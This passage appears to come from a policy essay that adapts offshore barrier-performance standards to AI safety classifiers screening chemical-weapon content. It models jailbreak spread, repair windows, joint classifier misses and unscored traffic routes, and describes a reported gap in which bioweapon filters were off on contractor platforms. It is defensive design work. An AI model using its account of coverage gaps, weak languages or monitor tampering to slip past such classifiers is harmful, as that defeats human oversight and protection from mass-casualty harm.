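Engineers who count layers of protection multiply how often a dangerous event begins by the chance that each layer fails. If an event begins 10 times a year and each of two independent layers fails 1 time in 10, an accident follows about once in 10 years. Even if the layers share no blind spots, an attacker makes this calculation less reliable because the number of attempts is not fixed. People who find that one layer is weak will come back more often.

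### Hazards that learn

The most serious objection to using offshore criteria for classifiers is that fire behaves the same way from year to year, while an attacker studies the barrier and tells others what works.

Suppose that a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests when testers measure it. Someone then publishes a jailbreak that succeeds 90% of the time, and by the evening half of all harmful requests use it. The miss rate has become

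0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 90% = 45.5%,

while the test report still gives 1%.

Security teams therefore tend to assume that attackers will find holes, and put their effort into continual testing and rapid repair. On this view, a performance standard could do harm. Staff may concentrate on passing a fixed test, and a published limit, such as a maximum conversation length or a list of tested languages, shows attackers where to try. Holes also stay open longer if every repair needs a new approval. Standards themselves are slow to change. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases, according to a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text.

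In Øien and colleagues' method, an operator has to meet performance requirements continuously, not just once. The operator checks performance at regular intervals, and a deviation means that the barrier is impaired. PSA also expects risks to change during operation and wants barriers to have margins for changed assumptions. Continual testing and rapid repair are therefore ways of meeting a standard, which can specify how often to test and how fast to repair.

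The benefit can be calculated in much the same way as for a shutdown valve. Frequent testing does not reduce a classifier's ordinary misses, but a jailbreak that people have begun to share resembles a hidden fault, since it stays open until the operator discovers and closes it. Suppose that new jailbreaks begin to circulate at random at a rate *λ*, that the operator tests for them at intervals of *τ*, and that a repair takes *R*. Each one stays open for an average of

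*W* = *τ*/2 + *R*,

and the share of time in which at least one is open is

1 − e^(−*λW*).

With six new jailbreaks a year, a test every 30 days and five days for a repair, *W* is 20 days and the classifier is vulnerable to at least one jailbreak 28% of the time. With weekly tests and one-day repairs, *W* is 4.5 days and the share falls to 7%. The calculation optimistically assumes that each test finds every jailbreak in circulation. Testers would be more likely to find them if they watched public forums and social media, as the EU code suggests.

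The two-minute rule for guards also has a counterpart, since each block warns the operator that someone may be probing the barrier, and the operator can respond before the person succeeds. If the classifier misses 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone with unlimited tries has a 95% chance of getting through within about 300. If the operator suspends the account after ten blocks, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. It rises to 39% for someone with five accounts. A person who develops the jailbreak on another company's model may get through on the first try, without setting off an alarm.

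The reply therefore answers part of the objection. A standard can include testing and repair, and an auditor can check whether an operator keeps a commitment to weekly tests and one-day repairs. The objection still applies to a reliability figure that nobody updates. Øien and colleagues have not tried their method on a barrier whose main task is to recognise disguised attacks, so the offshore work shows how such a requirement could be written but not how well it would work in practice.

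Rapid repair has its own risks, as Cloudflare found when a bad file spread across its network. An operator who promises to repair jailbreaks within a day also needs to test each repair and release it in stages, because a faulty repair may do more damage than the jailbreak.

Secrecy is easier to handle. The EU code lets companies leave out of the published summary any details that would undermine a safeguard, while the AI Office receives the full report. An operator could likewise publish the miss rate and repair time its standard requires, and show the list of weak languages only to the auditor.

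## A performance standard written out for one classifier

The standard below is for an invented classifier that screens the answers of a public chat service. The service handles 10 million exchanges a day, and its model is capable enough in chemistry to help someone make a chemical weapon. A separate input classifier screens users' prompts. Every figure in the standard is illustrative.

The aim is to stop the service from showing anyone an answer that meaningfully helps with making a chemical weapon. An answer counts as harmful if it covers a topic on a dated list and has at least half the detail the unguarded model would give. The standard applies to the output classifier, its threshold and the software that stops the answer. An answer that the classifier flags but the software still shows is a failure, because the aim concerns what the user sees.

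Eligible exchanges are all text exchanges with the model, including those of staff, contractors and testers. A dagger (†) marks a figure that has no accepted derivation.

| Criterion | Requirement | Measure | How the operator checks it | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: response time | Show at most 20† tokens of a harmful answer before stopping it, and score 99% of text blocks within 0.3 seconds | Tokens shown from the first harmful one onwards; scoring time per block | Send marked test answers through every live route | Hold back each answer until the classifier has scored all of it |
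| Reliability: misses | Miss at most 5%† of harmful answers, both on test set CW-1 and in every language with over 1%† of traffic | Harmful answers let through, as a share of those tested | An outside team tests fresh samples, large enough to support the limit with 95% confidence | Refuse chemistry questions in the affected languages, and repair the classifier within 7† days |
| Reliability: false blocks | At the same threshold, stop at most 0.1%† of harmless answers, and at most 2%† of harmless answers about chemistry | Harmless answers stopped, as a share of those scored | Run a harmless test set and review a random sample of blocked answers | Retrain the classifier; raise the threshold only if the miss limit still holds |
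| Availability: coverage | Score at least 99.9% of eligible exchanges each week with the approved model version and threshold. Allowed: one outage of up to 30 minutes in any 30 days, if the service refuses all eligible traffic during it | Exchanges with a valid score, as a share of all eligible exchanges in the traffic logs | Compare the traffic logs with the classifier's logs | Close the affected route and rescore its stored answers within 24 hours |
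| Independence: joint misses | Let at most 1%† of harmful exchanges past both the input and the output classifier | Items that both miss, as a share of those tested | Run both on the same items before changing either; an untested pair counts as a breach | Restore the last pair that passed |
| Survivability: load | Meet the limits on misses, coverage and response time for 48† hours at ten† times normal load | The same measures, taken under load | Load-test an isolated copy with an unusually high share of suspicious exchanges | Cap traffic at the highest load that passed |
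| Survivability: no reviewers | Meet the miss limit for 7† days with no human reviewers; false blocks may rise to 0.5%† | The same two error rates, without reviewers' decisions | Compare automatic decisions with reviewers' decisions on one sample | Refuse the topics that depend on reviewers |
| Survivability: interference | Give the guarded model and its agents no write access to the classifier, threshold, routing or logs | Number of such permissions, which must be zero | Audit permissions, and have a test agent try to make changes in an isolated copy | Revoke the access, reload the approved version and rescore all traffic since the last clean audit |

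The last column covers what to do when the classifier falls short, because NOPSEMA lists the lack of such direction as a common weakness of offshore standards. NOPSEMA's suggestions range from adding another measure to shutting down all or part of the facility. For a chat service, the equivalent of a partial shutdown is to refuse requests in one language, on one topic or through one route.

### Deriving the figures from the harm

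The derivation should start with the deaths that the barrier has to prevent. Clymer and colleagues calculate risk as the number of attempts a year, times the damage a successful attempt does, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose that ten novices a year try to make a chemical weapon, that a success kills 100 people on average, and that an unguarded assistant raises the chance of success from 0.2% to 1.2%. The assistant then adds

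10 × 100 × (0.012 − 0.002) = 10 expected deaths a year.

If the company has set its limit at 0.1 expected deaths a year, the safeguards must remove 99% of the added risk. If that risk falls in proportion to the harmful answers withheld, at most 1% of harmful exchanges may get past both classifiers, which is the joint limit in the table.

The 5% limit on the output classifier's misses is derived from the 1% limit on misses by both classifiers. If each classifier misses 5% and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same 0.25%, so the 1% limit allows a correlation of up to about 0.16. If the correlation were 0.43, as it was between Yang's two Anthropic judges, each classifier would have to miss no more than about 2.3% to meet the joint limit.

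The coverage figure also follows from the joint limit. An exchange that neither classifier scores is effectively missed by both, so leaving 0.1% unscored adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the joint miss rate, a tenth of that limit.

The weak step is the assumption that risk falls in proportion to the answers withheld, because people can try again. The effort-based model of Clymer and colleagues therefore treats safeguards as a delay. Write *Q* for the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day with an unguarded assistant, and *E*(*r*) for the extra days it takes to get *r* of them past the safeguards. A novice with *r* answers has the same chance of success either way, but reaches that point later:

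*p*(guarded, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(unguarded, after *r*/*Q* days).

Suppose a plan needs 100 answers and an assistant without safeguards supplies ten a day. If evading safeguards adds 0.3 days per answer, the plan takes 40 days instead of ten. Someone who gives up after 20 days has 50 answers, which the assistant without safeguards would have supplied in five days.

A company using this method would write a minimum evasion time into its standard. There is no accepted way to convert that time into a miss rate, because a 5% miss rate can mean scattered failures that are hard to exploit or a single trick that always works. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field lacked a systematic way to turn safeguard tests into risk estimates, and they call their own model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The AI Security Institute likewise says its work tries to answer which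 metrics to use and which thresholds to set for a given level of risk. Until those questions are answered, the 5% and 1% figures are judgements, although the arithmetic makes them look like calculated results.

The same paper suggests a way to set a repair deadline. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appeared suddenly and the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that responded within one month would have been in time. But the one-month figure is an arbitrary placeholder, as is the seven-day deadline in the table, and a month would be far too long if a jailbreak let someone cause mass harm in a few days.

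For response time, 20 tokens is a guess, and experts on chemical weapons would have to judge how short a useful fragment of an answer can be. The 0.3 seconds depends on how long users will wait, not on the harm. Preventing harm and keeping delays low can conflict. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip design, OpenAI sometimes runs its safety reasoning model asynchronously so that users don't have to wait for the result. Under the example standard, a check that finished after the user had read the answer would be a breach.

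The limit on false blocks comes from current practice. Cunningham and colleagues tuned several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, so the figure is realistic. Deriving the limit from harm would mean deciding how many mistaken refusals are acceptable to stop one dangerous answer, and there is no agreed number. The load factor and the durations would come from the operator's record of surges and staff shortages, plus a safety margin, though there is no settled method for choosing that margin. The ban on write access needs no calculation, because the guarded model has no legitimate reason to change its own monitor.

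### Which traffic counts

The definition of eligible traffic can matter more than the percentage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

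Anthropic's previous risk report had not included these platforms as a source of risk. A company that likewise left them out of its definition of eligible traffic could have reported 100% coverage throughout. The example standard therefore explicitly includes contractors and takes the total from the traffic logs, since the problem would not have appeared in the classifier's own logs.

The case also supports rescoring as a response to a breach. Anthropic used a newer model to screen all user input from the period, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, according to The Next Web. Rescoring can show whether anyone exploited the gap if the company has kept the transcripts, but it can't undo answers already given.

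### When an offshore operator must report

Australian operators have to notify the regulator when certain barriers deteriorate. NOPSEMA's *Damage, loss or removal of a technical or other control measure* (2025), a note dated 31 October, requires notification when all three of these conditions hold:

1. The barrier is damaged, lost, removed or otherwise impaired.
2. As a result, it cannot meet the performance standard in the facility's safety case, which NOPSEMA has accepted.
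3. The standard does not explicitly allow the impairment.

In one of the note's examples, a periodic test finds that a gas detector has failed dangerously. The operator does not have to notify NOPSEMA, because the standard allows one such failure in each fire zone. The system was designed with enough detectors to stay reliable without one. If the standard had not described this redundancy, the operator would have to notify NOPSEMA of the same failure.

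In another example, one of two firewater pumps fails to start during a weekly test. Either pump could supply all the water needed, but the standard requires both to be available at all times, so the operator must report the failure. The standard can exempt planned maintenance if it includes a justification and conditions, such as the longest time a pump may be out of service.

In both examples a unit has failed and the remaining equipment can still do the job. The outcomes differ because of what the operator wrote down beforehand. This gives operators a reason to write generous allowances. Offshore, the main check is NOPSEMA's power to reject the safety case. A chat company that wrote its own standard without such a regulator could make almost any impairment permissible.

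NOPSEMA's *Notification, Reporting and Recording Requirements for Incidents* (2025) requires the operator to telephone as soon as practicable, to send a written report within three days of the event (or of becoming aware of it), and normally to report the root cause within 30 days of the event.

### Four impairments of the classifier

The rule covers only Australian offshore facilities, so "reportable" here means that the company would have to report the impairment if a regulator had accepted the example standard and applied the same rule. Suppose that each classifier initially misses 4% of harmful items and that 0.8% of harmful items get past both, so the barrier meets its standard.

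| Impairment | Impaired? | Meets the standard? | Does the standard allow it? | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute outage, all traffic refused | Yes | No: 99.8% coverage that week | Yes | No |
| 3% of traffic unscored for a week | Yes | No: 97% coverage | No | Yes |
| New language in which misses double | Only on a broad reading | No: 8% misses in that language | No | Yes |
| Both classifiers moved to one base model | Only on a broad reading | No: 1.5% joint misses | No | Yes |

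The outage affects about 139,000 exchanges if traffic is even, and it takes the week's coverage below 99.9%. But the standard allows one outage of up to 30 minutes in any 30 days if the service refuses all eligible traffic. A second outage within the 30 days would be reportable. Without the allowance, the first would also be reportable, even though nobody saw an unscreened answer. The refusals do not count towards the false-block limit, which covers only answers the classifier has scored. The allowance suits a chemical weapons classifier, but an operator should not copy it into a standard for self-harm, where refusing all eligible traffic can itself do harm.

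The clearest case is when 3% of traffic, some 2.1 million exchanges, goes unscored for a week, perhaps because a new app uses a route that skips the output classifier. "Loss" is an adequate term here because the barrier is missing from part of the area it should protect, like a fire zone with no detectors.

The effect on risk depends on the input classifier. If it still screens the route, and harmful requests are as common there as elsewhere, the joint miss rate rises only to

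0.97 × 0.8% + 0.03 × 4% ≈ 0.9%,

which is within the limit of 1%. If the same fault disables both classifiers, the joint miss rate is about 3.8%. The gap is reportable in either case because coverage has its own limit. That is sensible, since someone who discovered the route could send every request through it.

In the language case, the service becomes popular in a country whose language the classifier handles badly, and the classifier misses 8% of harmful answers in it. If the new language accounts for 2% of harmful answers, the overall miss rate rises only from 4% to 4.08%. Test set CW-1 contains nothing in the language, so its result does not change. The impairment is reportable only because the standard also limits misses in every language with over 1% of traffic.

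A doubled miss rate would not be reportable on its own. If misses had risen from 2% to 4%, the classifier would resemble a flowline in NOPSEMA's note whose wall has corroded substantially but is still thicker than the minimum. The operator monitors the wall more often but does not have to report the corrosion. The 1% traffic cut-off is more troubling, because it reflects the cost of testing rather than the risk. The limit would not cover a language with 0.5% of traffic, however attractive that language was to an attacker.

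Moving both classifiers to one base model can improve each one but make the pair worse. Suppose each classifier's miss rate falls from 4% to 3%, but the two now fail on more of the same items, so joint misses rise from 0.8% to 1.5%. The pair then breaches its limit and the change is reportable. The change would not be reportable if joint misses had risen only to 0.9%. If the company had made the change without testing the pair, that would count as a breach under the example standard.

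A ban on shared base models would be simpler to audit than a limit on joint misses, but it might rule out better designs, such as the single exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues found more robust than separate input and output classifiers. Diversity still helped in another of their experiments, where the best pair of classifiers was a probe and an external classifier. That pair's scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. The limit on joint misses lets an operator use either approach if the measured result is good enough.

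### When nothing is damaged

The wording fits the new language and the shared base model least well. The earlier version of the rule in NOPSEMA's *Damage to safety-critical equipment* (2024) covered only "the physical parts of the facility", so it would have excluded both cases, since neither involves a change to a physical part. The current rule covers technical and other control measures, which can include procedures and people, so software fits more easily.

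In the base-model case, the protection the two classifiers give together has deteriorated, although neither classifier has become worse. NOPSEMA's August 2025 guidance could still cover this, because it counts an impairment that prevents a control measure "or its associated system" from meeting the standard, and the two classifiers would be the system.

The new language is harder to count as an impairment because only the inputs have changed, not the classifier. NOPSEMA defines the relevant kind of impairment partly as one that could limit a barrier's ability to prevent or mitigate a major accident. That definition covers this case if an impairment does not have to be a change in the barrier itself. There is some offshore precedent for that reading. In its guidance on control measures, NOPSEMA lists as a type of control failure a back-up power supply that has not broken but can no longer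 meet demand because people have added emergency electrical systems over the years.

In the same guidance, NOPSEMA criticises operators who do not review their performance standards against actual well data. That is probably the closest offshore match to a change in what users type, but NOPSEMA treats it as a weakness in the standard, not an event to report.

Even on the broad reading, the conditions are less distinct for a classifier than for a flowline. An inspector can see that a flowline has corroded before checking whether it is still thick enough. With the new language, the high miss rate is the only evidence that the classifier is impaired and also the evidence that it breaches the standard, so the words "as a result" no longer connect two separate findings. A version of the rule for classifiers could replace the condition about damage with a simpler condition that the barrier, or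 the traffic it receives, has changed.

Deadlines are also difficult to apply because a language's share of traffic grows gradually, whereas a pump fails to start on a particular day. The operator learns of a problem with the language only by testing for it, so an operator that never tested would never have anything to report. The example standard closes this loophole for pairs of classifiers by counting an untested pair as a breach. It should also count any untested language that passes 1% of traffic as a breach.
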